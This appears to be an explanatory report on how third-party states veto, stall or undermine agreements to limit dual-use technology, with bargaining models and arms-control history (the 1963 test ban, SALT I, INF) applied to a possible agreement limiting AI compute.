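# How third parties block or stall agreements to control dual-use technology, and what this means for AI compute

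## What is a third-party veto over a technology agreement?

A third-party veto over a technology agreement is the power of a state outside the core bargain to stop the agreement, delay it or make it worthless. If two governments agree to hold back on some machine, material or chip, a third may make a part that the plan depends on, have a vote in the body that must approve the text, or be able to build what the other two have given up.

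Arms-control negotiators and export-licensing officials have dealt with this problem for decades, and it now affects artificial intelligence (AI) too. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open an incident channel. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither step limits any hardware. An agreement that did would affect factories, data centres and export revenues in countries that had no part in negotiating it.

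### Why dual-use technology is harder to limit than a weapon

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's export rules define it in much the same way, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The EU's control list includes electronics and computers alongside nuclear materials and aerospace systems. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if someone intends it for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. An official therefore cannot always tell from the item alone whether a sale is lawful, because that can depend on what the buyer plans to do with it.

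A ban on nuclear warheads barely affects civilian life. Limiting a dual-use item requires either separating the forbidden use from the permitted one or restricting both and accepting the economic loss. But Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that dual use does not by itself defeat arms control, since every modern arms control deal limits something with a civilian use. They sorted twenty-four technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Deeper integration means an inspector would see more unrelated secrets.

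Warships are easy to tell from cargo vessels, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 managed without inspections. A civilian nuclear programme looks much like the early stages of a weapons programme, but nuclear plants are separate from most other activity, so states could let inspectors in at tolerable risk. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies, such as drones and cyber weapons, that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

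That conclusion applies only partly to an agreement on hardware. Vaynman and Volpe are writing about military AI systems whose purpose is hidden in source code. Enforcing a limit on the number of chips does not require knowing what they are used for. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues favour chips for a related reason: they are physical, and so easier to control than data or algorithms. They think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort, though not today. But a limit that ignores purpose also falls on civilian users, which increases the number of states with something to lose.

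Private ownership adds to the difficulty. A government can order its own arsenal to stop making missiles, but the firms that make AI chips sell worldwide, answer to shareholders, and work under several governments.

### From a chipmaking machine to a training run

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and nearly every stage of the supply chain for those chips has few alternative suppliers.

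The AI chip supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Chipmakers use these machines to produce logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors, and TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates this step. A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside it and feeds it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step known as advanced packaging. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

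Some links in the supply chain are tighter than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the packaging and memory supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. Phones and personal computers use the same advanced processes, so an AI company short of processors can outbid a phone maker. An AI company short of memory has to wait until someone builds more capacity.

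Finished chips go into data centres. A common unit for counting them is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site drawing 10 megawatts holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a training run, thousands of chips work together to adjust the numbers that make up an AI model. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs.

A compute agreement would limit, track or inspect the chips used for large-scale AI. None is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also forbids keeping chips with the combined computing power of more than 16 H100s together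 outside a monitored site.

An H100 running at about half its rated speed, in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, sixteen of them would take about two years to reach the draft's ceiling, while a 10-megawatt data centre would take about 28 hours.

Other proposals rely on different tools. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven include data-centre inspections, but only two include a cap on chip production. These differences determine whose cooperation an agreement needs. A production cap needs the cooperation of governments that host chip factories, while data-centre inspections need that of governments in the countries where the chips end up.

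One of the main arguments for controlling compute is that so few producers make it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists this alongside four others: advanced AI requires compute, large installations are detectable, hardware can be withheld, and its quantity can be measured. The Board reasons that with so few producers, a verification system needs the consent of fewer players. This is true, but it also makes each of those producers very hard to replace.

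### Two parties, many parties, and arrangements for the meantime

A bilateral agreement has two members. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to give up their intermediate-range missiles. A multilateral agreement has three or more members. It often has an entry-into-force threshold, which is the number, share or list of states that must ratify the treaty before it binds anyone. An interim arrangement is a temporary or partial deal, between two or more members, used until a fuller one is ready. Scher and colleagues, for example, pair their full draft agreement with a staged version that builds up to it.

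Not all of these agreements are treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Informal agreements can still matter a great deal, and some of the main export-control groups are based on them.

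The Convention also defines a "third State" as any state that is not a party to the treaty. That definition is too broad here, because it would cover every state outside a US-Chinese treaty, and most of them could not block or stall it. In this report, a third party is a state that did not negotiate the core bargain but whose security, income or technology the bargain directly affects. A third party is pivotal if the agreement cannot enter into force or achieve its purpose without it. A pivotal state that withholds its consent, whether permanently or in the hope of better terms, is a holdout.

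### Four ways to block

In a hypothetical example, states A and B lead the world in AI and own five million advanced chips each. They agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A third state, C, has 100,000 chips, is the only country that makes a certain lithography machine, and is a military ally of A.

C's first option is a **formal veto**, a power to block that comes from a rule. Suppose A and B want the backing of an export-control group that C belongs to. If the group acts only by consensus, C can stop it from adopting anything by objecting. A treaty that required C's ratification would give C the same power. Such rules are common. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* describes four groups that coordinate exports of sensitive technology, and all four decide everything by consensus. In one of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China blocked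 India's bid for membership in 2016. But a formal veto applies only to decisions made under the rule that grants it, so A and B can still sign their own agreement without the group's backing.

Suppose they do. They plan to count every new chip from the factory onwards, so they need C's records of machine sales and a ban on sales to outsiders. Only C's government can order the release of those records or impose the ban. This gives C a **supply veto**, which comes from control of an input that the agreement depends on. C can exercise it by continuing to sell machines to a fourth country, which then makes chips that nobody has counted. C can also withhold supply, as the United States did with high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI reports that American export rules effectively closed the Chinese market to this memory, although Samsung alone had shipped an estimated seven million stacks there in December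 2024.

C might instead use the chips it already has. With 100,000 of them, it could finish a run ten times larger than A and B's ceiling in little more than a day. **Outside capability** is what a state outside the agreement can build or sell, and it may make the members' restraint ineffective. C's single run would defeat the agreement's purpose if A and B feared what any model of that size could do, whoever controlled it. But it would change little if each feared only that the other would pull ahead, since C has just one per cent of the chips.

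Scher and colleagues hold the second view. They expect the next closest developer to undermine a US-Chinese halt that lacks global enforcement, probably within a couple of years. A developer outside the agreement need not own the chips it uses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get round controls that rely on a chip's location.

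Last, C can put **pressure on an ally that is party to the agreement**. For example, C might tell A privately that it will close A's air bases if the deal goes ahead. A then asks B for more time, or for an exemption that B cannot accept. C needs neither a vote nor the technology to do this, only control over something else that A values. This route is also the hardest to document, because B sees A hesitate but may never learn why.

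One state may hold several of these powers, and a remedy for one does not work on the others. If A and B abandon consensus voting, C loses its formal veto but still has its machines. In the real chip industry, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are the obvious candidates for a supply veto, while the concern about outside capability applies to a different and longer list of countries.

### Refusal and stalling

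A holdout is refusing if it would not consent on any terms the others could offer, and stalling if it would consent later or in return for something. A stalling holdout uses the time to demand more or to gain from the delay itself. Governments rarely say which they are doing, so observers have to judge from their conduct.

The most useful sign that C is willing to sign is a condition that the others can meet. If C says it will sign once inspectors agree to stay out of its machine factory, A and B can accept and see whether it does. West Germany raised this kind of objection to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe recount that in 1967 officials in Bonn worried that Soviet inspectors would use their visits to steal civilian nuclear technology. The worry was specific, and Bonn went on to play a key part in negotiating the inspection rules. A condition that changes every time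 somebody meets it, or that would make the agreement ineffective, suggests that C is refusing.

Requests for delay are harder to interpret. A request with a deadline and a specific task, such as a parliamentary vote or a technical study, suggests that the state intends to decide. An open-ended request suggests stalling, especially if C is buying chips in the meantime.

When C links its consent to an unrelated dispute, say over tariffs or a border, it is usually willing to consent in return for a concession in that dispute. The link can also disguise a refusal, if C picks a dispute that it knows A and B cannot settle.

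None of these signs is conclusive, because C has reasons to mislead. A state that would settle for little can get more by appearing unwilling to sign, and a state that will never sign may keep negotiating to avoid being blamed for ending the talks. How much a state can gain by such bluffing is a question for bargaining theory.

The distinction between stalling and refusing also weakens over time, at least for AI, because a long enough stall by C could have the same effect as a refusal. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that rate, training runs would grow about sixteenfold during a two-year stall, before any limit applied. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes it more likely that hardware will spread and that today's bottlenecks will ease.

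### The claim to be tested

Saying that a third state could block an agreement is different from saying that the agreement will fail without that state's consent. The second claim implies a historical pattern, in which agreements between some states to limit a dual-use technology fail when an affected third state withholds its consent. Failure can mean that the states never sign, that the treaty never enters into force, or that it enters into force and the technology spreads anyway. A case supports the claim only if the third state's conduct caused the failure. If the parties fell out over something else, the case is not evidence for the claim, even if a third state was objecting at the time.

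Scher and colleagues worry about the next developer in line, but they expect nearly all other states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, some of them reluctantly and under threat of sanctions. No one has tried such a coalition, and experience with export-control groups is mixed. China and Russia never joined the Australia Group, which has coordinated controls on chemical and biological materials since 1985. The Elcano Royal Institute judges the group more efficient without strategic rivals, but also reports that the two countries, both major suppliers, can sell many of the listed dual-use products under looser rules.

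## Why can one refusal undo a deal that the others want?

A state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because it hopes refusing will bring a better offer. If the others cannot go ahead without that state, its refusal stops them too, even when the deal's benefits far outweigh its drawbacks. Economists and political scientists have modelled several versions of this problem, and a small example with invented numbers is enough to explain most of them.

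### The price of C's consent

Suppose states A and B want to limit a technology. Each gains 10 if a third state, C, joins them. If C stays out, A and B each lose 2, because C pulls ahead while they hold back. With no deal, everyone gets 0. C loses 4 by joining, perhaps because it exports less or because inspectors would see its secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's research suggests that this loss would be larger if the technology were deeply integrated into C's economy.

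If all three restrain themselves, A and B gain 20 between them and C loses 4. That leaves a surplus of 16, which they can divide through a side-payment to C. Any payment from 4 to 20 leaves nobody worse off than with no deal. C would refuse less, and A and B would refuse to pay more. If A and B negotiate as one side and split the surplus equally with C, each side gets 8. The payment is then 12, of which 4 covers C's loss, and A and B keep 4 each.

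C can charge this much even if it is small and weak. The most it can charge is 20, because that is what A and B would forgo without it. This limit would be the same if C had only one factory, provided nobody could replace it.

The ceiling also depends on who commits first. Suppose A and B sign a treaty they cannot leave, and then approach C. If C refuses, they each lose 2 instead of getting 0, so they would pay up to 24 to bring it in.

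### A second state with the same power

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "veto player" for an actor who must agree before a change can happen. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that all veto players prefer to the status quo, or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. Tsebelis was writing mainly about national politics, but the same logic applies to states choosing between a deal and no deal.

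If the example includes a fourth state, D, then A and B need both C and D to join in order to gain their 10 each. Joining costs D 4 as well, so the surplus falls from 16 to 12, and the deal is still well worth making. But if C and D each ask for 12, the price that split the surplus equally when only C was needed, they want 24 in total. A and B have only 20 to give, so the deal fails. If C and D had each asked for 8, then C, D and the A-B side would each have come out 4 ahead. But C has little reason to lower its price to 8 if it expects D to give way instead.

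D's interests are identical to C's. In Tsebelis's theory, a veto player who wants exactly what an existing one wants is no extra obstacle, because any change that satisfies one satisfies the other. With side-payments, D can be an extra obstacle, because it can agree with C about everything and still demand its own 12.

Dealing with C and D in turn does not help much either. If A and B pay C 12 and cannot get it back, they still need D's consent to gain their 20, so D can ask for anything up to 20. If they pay D the full 20, they end up 12 worse off than if they had never started. They will therefore be reluctant to pay C before D has signed, and C and D will each want to sign last.

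### Payment for not selling

C's cost of 4 might be the profit on a machine it would otherwise export. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) worked out how much a seller can earn when a sale would harm states other than the buyer. Their model has one seller, one indivisible object and several possible buyers. Each buyer puts a value on the object and suffers a loss if another buyer gets it, and the size of the loss depends on which buyer that is. The seller announces its rules in advance, including what it will do if a particular state refuses to take part. A state can't protect itself by refusing, because a sale to a rival hurts it whether or not it took part.

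The seller earns most by threatening each state with the sale that would hurt it most, then charging it slightly less than that harm to call off the sale. If every possible sale would harm others by more than the object is worth to the buyer, the seller does best to keep the object and collect payments from everyone. In the example, a fourth country might offer C a profit of 4 on the machine, while the sale would harm A and B by 10 each. C does better to keep the machine and collect up to 20 from A and B.

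The seller cannot charge as precisely if it does not know how much each buyer values the object or how much harm each would do with it, but it still gains from the buyers' fear of each other. Jehiel and colleagues computed a case with two buyers, where the object's value to each buyer and the harm that buyer would do to the other could each range from 0 to 1. The seller's best minimum price was 3/4, compared with 1/2 when a sale harmed nobody. The seller also collected at least 3/8 from each buyer, even one with no chance of getting the object.

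These results assume that everyone believes the seller will carry out its threat if a state refuses to pay, and keep its promise once a state has paid. Ukraine, the opening case Jehiel and colleagues use, could make its promise believable by destroying the nuclear missiles it inherited from the Soviet Union. A promise not to export machines is weaker because C can take the 20 and raise the question again next year, so A and B would be wise to pay in instalments.

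A and B can also defend themselves by acting together. Jehiel and colleagues find that when the states facing the seller can pay one another, they can usually reach an arrangement that leaves them better off. For instance, A and B might pay the fourth country not to buy. But a seller who expects this can design an offer that tempts some of them to stop cooperating. This would be easier if C were allied with A or B.

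### Why waiting can pay

Suppose A and B offer C a price of 6 today, which leaves it 2 after its cost. C thinks they are equally likely to offer 12 or 6 next year, so the expected price is 9, which would leave it 5. C values a gain next year at nine tenths of the same gain today (a discount factor of 0.9), so waiting is worth 4.5. Since accepting now is worth only 2, C stalls.

C would stall even if it thought the higher price was much less likely. With the other numbers unchanged, it should wait a year if it sees more than about a 4% chance of getting that price. But if a year of unrestrained competition between A and B reduced C's payoff by more than 2.5, C would do better to accept the 6.

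A and B can reason in the same way. If C insists on 12, agreeing leaves them 8, but they would keep 14 if C came down to 6. They should wait a year if they think there is more than about a 15% chance that C will do so. Both sides may therefore hold out at once, each expecting the other to give in.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models a deal between two states in two stages. The first is what game theorists call a war of attrition. Both states prefer either of two versions of the deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Going without a deal harms both, and whichever state gives in first accepts the other's preferred version. In the second stage they carry out the deal, and each may be tempted to cheat.

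Earlier theorists had concentrated on the cheating. They argued that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time can keep an agreement going, because each can punish the other later. Fearon agreed, but showed that the same long future makes the bargaining harder. If a deal will last, getting the better version is worth more, and one more year of delay matters less. In his model, unless one side gives in at the start, the average delay is

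T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the values of the two versions to the first state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second state gets the remainder. The two c terms are each state's yearly cost of having no deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future, so patient states have a low r. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10% a year, which gives an average delay of one year. With r at 2% a year, the formula gives five years. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

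A fixed end date reduces the temptation to hold out. If the numbers in the A, B and C example are yearly amounts and the deal ends in three years no matter when C signs, a year of waiting uses up a third of the deal's life. C should then wait only if it sees at least about a one in five chance of the higher price. Fearon notes that governments often settle quickly when they cooperate on a short-lived problem, such as propping up a currency, while border disputes can last a very long time. He presents this as a broad comparison, not a test of the theory.

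Deadlines for talks work only if the negotiators believe the deadlines will hold. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let similar deadlines pass three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

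Fearon's model allows only two versions of the deal, but real states can usually compromise between them. He concedes that if each side knows exactly what the other would accept, models with intermediate offers typically predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when the states have secrets. If A and B do not know whether C would lose 4 or 10 by joining, C will claim that it would lose 10. A state that really would lose 10 may have to prove it by holding out longer than a bluffer would.

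Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the 1950s. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not trade away for little in return. Fearon interprets this as holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded instead that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine. The years of failed talks are consistent with both interpretations.

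The model also helps to explain where holdouts appear. If governments think that nobody could detect cheating, they have no reason to bargain seriously, since no deal would survive. Open bargaining over terms therefore suggests that the parties think the agreement could work. There should be few serious negotiations for a holdout to block in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" of technologies that are hard to inspect.

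### Free riding

C in the example gains nothing from A and B's restraint, but many outsiders do benefit from an agreement without taking on its obligations, which gives them a different reason to stay out. This is called free riding, and much of the theory about it comes from work on environmental treaties.

No outside authority can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving (Barrett, 1994, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tests that economists generally use. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

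The tests are easiest to see with different numbers. Suppose that each of ten states would lose 5 by restraining itself, and that each state's restraint is worth 2 to each of the ten, including itself. Three is the smallest group that gains by acting together, since each member gets 6 and loses 5. If one of the three leaves, the other two would get only 4 for the 5 they each lose, so they stop restraining themselves too. The state that left then gets nothing, so it is better off staying. In a group of four, each member gets 8 and loses 5, a gain of 3. But a state that leaves still gets 6 from the other three and loses nothing, so it leaves. The group settles at three members who gain 1 each, although all ten states would gain 15 each if everyone joined.

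The group would settle at the same size if there were a hundred states. Barrett similarly concluded from two models, one of them a repeated game, that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what would happen without cooperation. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the classic models of this kind typically predict groups of two or three members. They add that larger groups can form when countries differ, but mainly by including countries that contribute little.

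In these small groups, as in the deal between A, B and C, every member is pivotal, and each stays because the others would give up if it left. If the others would carry on anyway, leaving becomes attractive.

Grabisch and colleagues contrast this with a second school of theorists, who assume that any departure brings down the whole agreement. Even an agreement among all countries can then be stable, because nobody gains by leaving. A and B can therefore stop C from free riding only if they would abandon the deal without it, which gives C a veto.

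Side-payments do not remove the problem, because someone has to make sure that the payers pay. A and B would each rather the other paid C's 12. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain when the agreement has to enforce itself. He writes that payments in the ozone treaty mainly shifted the difficulty to getting rich countries to pay poor ones.

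### What an interim deal does to C's price

So far A and B have had to choose between a full deal with C and no deal. Suppose they find a narrower interim arrangement without C that is worth 6 to each. They might, for example, limit only the activities that each fears most from the other.

C's consent would now raise the others' gain from 6 each to 10 each, a total improvement of 8, so they will pay at most 8 for it. C's cost is still 4, so its price can now range only from 4 to 8, instead of from 4 to 20. An equal split of the surplus would now pay C 6 instead of 12, and its largest possible profit falls from 16 to 4.

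| Gain to A and B, each, without C | Range for C's price | Effect if C refuses |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 to 20 | No deal |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | The narrower deal continues |
| 9 | None, as C's consent adds only 2 | Nothing of value is lost |

The interim arrangement weakens C's position because it gives A and B something to fall back on. It also means they gain less from moving to the full deal. With D back in the example, C and D's consent would add 8 to the value of the interim arrangement, but the two states would together lose 8 by consenting. That would leave no surplus, so the interim arrangement would become the final one.

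C may also profit from the restraint of the other two, perhaps by taking over their customers. If that profit is worth 3 a year, C gives up 7 by joining, and the others would have to pay it between 7 and 8. If it is worth 5, C gives up 9 by joining, but its participation is worth only 8 to the others, so no price would suit both sides. An interim arrangement can therefore remove a holdout's veto but also give it a reason to stay out permanently.

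The fallback may not last either. Suppose C's technology improves, so that the fallback is worth 6 to each of A and B this year, 2 next year and −2 the year after. The most they would pay C rises from 8 to 16 and then to 20, so C would do well to stall until the third year. A US-Chinese halt would follow the same course if Scher and colleagues are right that the next developer would undermine it within a couple of years. A and B would have to reach a settlement in the first year, when C has least to gain from refusing.

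### When some states can go ahead without the rest

C's veto in the original example depends on the assumption that A and B lose 2 each if C stays out. A critic of the claim that such deals need the third party's consent can reasonably reply that this assumption is often false. If a core of states gains from its own restraint, an outsider's refusal reduces that gain but does not stop the core from going ahead.

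The chance of being left out can also make C more cooperative. Fearon notes that a state that holds out in talks between several states risks the others reaching an agreement without it. In the stalling example, C should accept the 6 today if it thinks there is more than about a 56% chance that A and B will have gone ahead without it by next year and will offer it nothing. Fearon cites the talks over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on completing the European Community's internal market. When negotiations with Britain stalled, the French and German leaders raised the prospect of a free-trade area of their own.

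But Fearon applies this only to states not essential to the agreement. A and B cannot credibly threaten to go ahead without C if they would each lose 2 by doing so. For the threat to work, they need a version of the deal worth having without C, such as the interim arrangement.

A and B may also be able to penalize C for refusing. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained the spread of nuclear restraint as the result of collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two were rivals, but both gained if other states did not acquire nuclear weapons, and both had influence over weaker states. In the example, if A and B can impose a loss of 5 on C for staying out, C will join without payment, because it loses only 4 by joining. This requires A and B to stay united against C, which is harder if C is an ally of one of them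 or makes something they both need.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a more general reason to think that refusals need not be permanent. In its model, players keep forming and dissolving binding agreements, and they can build new agreements on top of earlier ones. Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everyone lasts once it is reached. Three players always reach one. Four or more are certain to reach one if they are impatient enough, or if their disputes over shares are small compared with what each would gain from full cooperation. Otherwise, it is an open question whether they could go on forming and dissolving partial agreements forever.

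As in the stalling example, the difficulty arises because a patient player loses little by waiting, and a player who does well under the current arrangement may refuse to let it become the baseline for dividing future gains. In his proof for three players, Heitzig assumes that a fixed rule already determines how they share the surplus from each new agreement, and that they can make side-payments of any size. C cannot demand 20 under these assumptions, so the proof does not cover the case of A, B and C. His result suggests that three states would reach a full agreement once they had settled the price, but disagreement over the price is why C withholds consent.

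A core of states can therefore make a deal without C if each member gains more from the others' restraint than it loses because C is unrestrained, and if that remains true for as long as the deal has to last. The core must also be able to carry out the deal without a vote or an input that only C can provide.

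## Which bilateral and interim arms limits held without a third party?

Between 1963 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to several limits on nuclear arms while other nuclear powers stayed outside. Four of these agreements and the 2013 interim nuclear deal between Iran and six powers are a fair test of the claim that such deals fail without the third party's consent. Each of the five took effect even though at least one affected outsider had not consented, and the shortest lasted two years.

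### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. American, Soviet and British negotiators drafted it in Moscow in July 1963. France had tested its first bomb three years earlier, and China was about a year from testing its own.

France came close to holding a formal veto over the 1963 test ban treaty. Article III, reproduced in NUS Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, says the treaty takes effect once all the "Original Parties" ratify it. The Soviet draft had named France as an original signatory. If France had stayed on the list, the treaty could not have taken effect until France, under President de Gaulle, ratified it. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the Soviet leader,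 Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 15 July to drop France. In return, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, accepted that it was important for France to join later. The treaty entered into force on 10 October.

China's refusal may even have made the deal more attractive to Moscow. On 18 July, Harriman reported a tentative theory that Khrushchev, unable to bring the Chinese in, would try to isolate China by signing up as many other countries as possible.

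The Americans tried harder with France. In June, according to a second U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, Washington told its ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, to let de Gaulle know that Kennedy would consider France's needs if a test ban looked likely. *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, delivered on 25 July, asked de Gaulle not to decide early. In it, Kennedy offered to "explore alternatives" that might make French testing in the three environments unnecessary. In practice that meant sharing nuclear information, and Kennedy kept the wording vague. Bohlen disliked this "fuzziness", according to notes to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, and feared the French would use the text against Washington if the help turned out to be limited.

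De Gaulle announced that France would not sign. In remarks reported in Time's *Cold War*, he said the agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody" and that France would go on arming itself. In *Memorandum from Under Secretary of State George W. Ball to President Kennedy*, dated 8 August, Ball (1963) advised against a further offer. He thought de Gaulle would accept nuclear help only without political conditions, and that giving it on those terms would damage American interests in Europe and NATO. If Ball was right, no offer would have suited both sides, but the treaty did not depend on a deal with France.

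France and China did not join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. By the usual counts, they carried out more than sixty such tests after the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified records, counts 331 earlier American tests and 221 Soviet ones. Judged only by the number of explosions, France and China undid perhaps an eighth of the treaty's benefit. The treaty was less effective at stopping the spread of weapons, since both countries had hydrogen bombs by 1968.

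In the early 1970s the Pentagon collected data on weapons effects from Pacific tests by France, which had not joined the treaty. State Department officials objected that this came close to taking part in the tests, and so to breaking the treaty, which the United States had joined. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, overruled them.

France gave up atmospheric tests under pressure from its Pacific neighbours, protesters and an adverse ruling by the International Court of Justice. The American help that Kennedy had hinted at came only afterwards. In June 1975 Kissinger passed on President Ford's approval of help with underground testing, partly to discourage France from resuming atmospheric tests. In 1980 a Chinese official told the American embassy that China could stop atmospheric testing sooner if it got similar help. Washington's decision is still unclear.

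An earlier, unwritten moratorium on nuclear tests is better evidence for the claim. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it cited the French tests among its reasons. Historians usually give more weight to the Berlin crisis and to Soviet weapons designers who wanted to test, so the French tests may have been more an excuse than a cause.

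The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force. Its negotiators described it as a first step towards a ban on all tests. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty followed in 1996 but has still not taken effect.

### The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972

In May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it was to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty. The United States could still go from 656 submarine launchers to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, provided each scrapped older launchers to make room (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

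Britain and France also had missile submarines, but they took no part in the talks and had no intention of accepting a limit. To Soviet planners, a British submarine missile was as dangerous as an American one, so the allies could in principle have built what the United States had given up.

The Soviet delegation said in a unilateral statement that it would tolerate the United States and its NATO allies having up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers between them. The United States already had 41 submarines, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies built more than that, the Soviet Union claimed the right to a matching increase. The American delegation answered that it did not accept this reasoning, but both governments still signed the agreement. The heading over the accompanying texts in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of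 the agreement separates unilateral statements from agreed ones.

The Soviet statement was not binding, but in it Moscow told Washington how much allied submarine building it would accept. Britain and France never exceeded that limit. When the agreement expired in October 1977, Britain had four missile submarines, and France had five in service or under construction.

Soviet negotiators asked for compensation for the allied submarines, but it is unclear whether the higher Soviet ceiling tacitly provided it. Adding the 144 allied launchers to the American 710 gives 854, still well below the Soviet limit of 950. The agreement also left out bombers and the number of warheads on each missile. The United States led in both, so the gap could have been compensation for several things at once.

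After 1977 the US and Soviet governments said they would keep to the limits while talks went on. At Vladivostok in 1974, the Soviet side had already dropped its demand to count third-country forces. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, mainly because relations had worsened and the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Britain and France had little to do with that outcome.

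### The INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of missiles instead of capping their number. According to Brookings (2016), it covered all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them within three years of its entry into force in June 1988.

For most of the negotiations, the Soviet Union insisted on counting British and French forces as well. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut Soviet missiles in Europe to 162, the number Britain and France had between them. Britain and France wanted their forces left out, and the United States supported them. The United States could hardly bargain away weapons it did not own, and it needed allied goodwill because Britain was about to host American cruise missiles.

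At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand to include British and French forces, but the summit collapsed over American research on missile defence. *Reykjavik and European Security* reports that Soviet spokesmen then said a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles would mean returning to the old terms, including that demand. In February 1987, Gorbachev offered to sign such a deal "without delay", as *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty* (2009) recounts, and the treaty signed that December left out the British and French forces.

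Because the demand came and went, it looks more like a bargaining chip than a condition. The main obstacle in 1986 was instead the Soviet insistence on linking everything to missile defence, according to the US Office of the Historian's *Milestones*.

The Soviet Union could drop the issue of British and French missiles without much risk. Most of them were on submarines, outside the class of weapon that the treaty covered, and the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads that could reach both countries.

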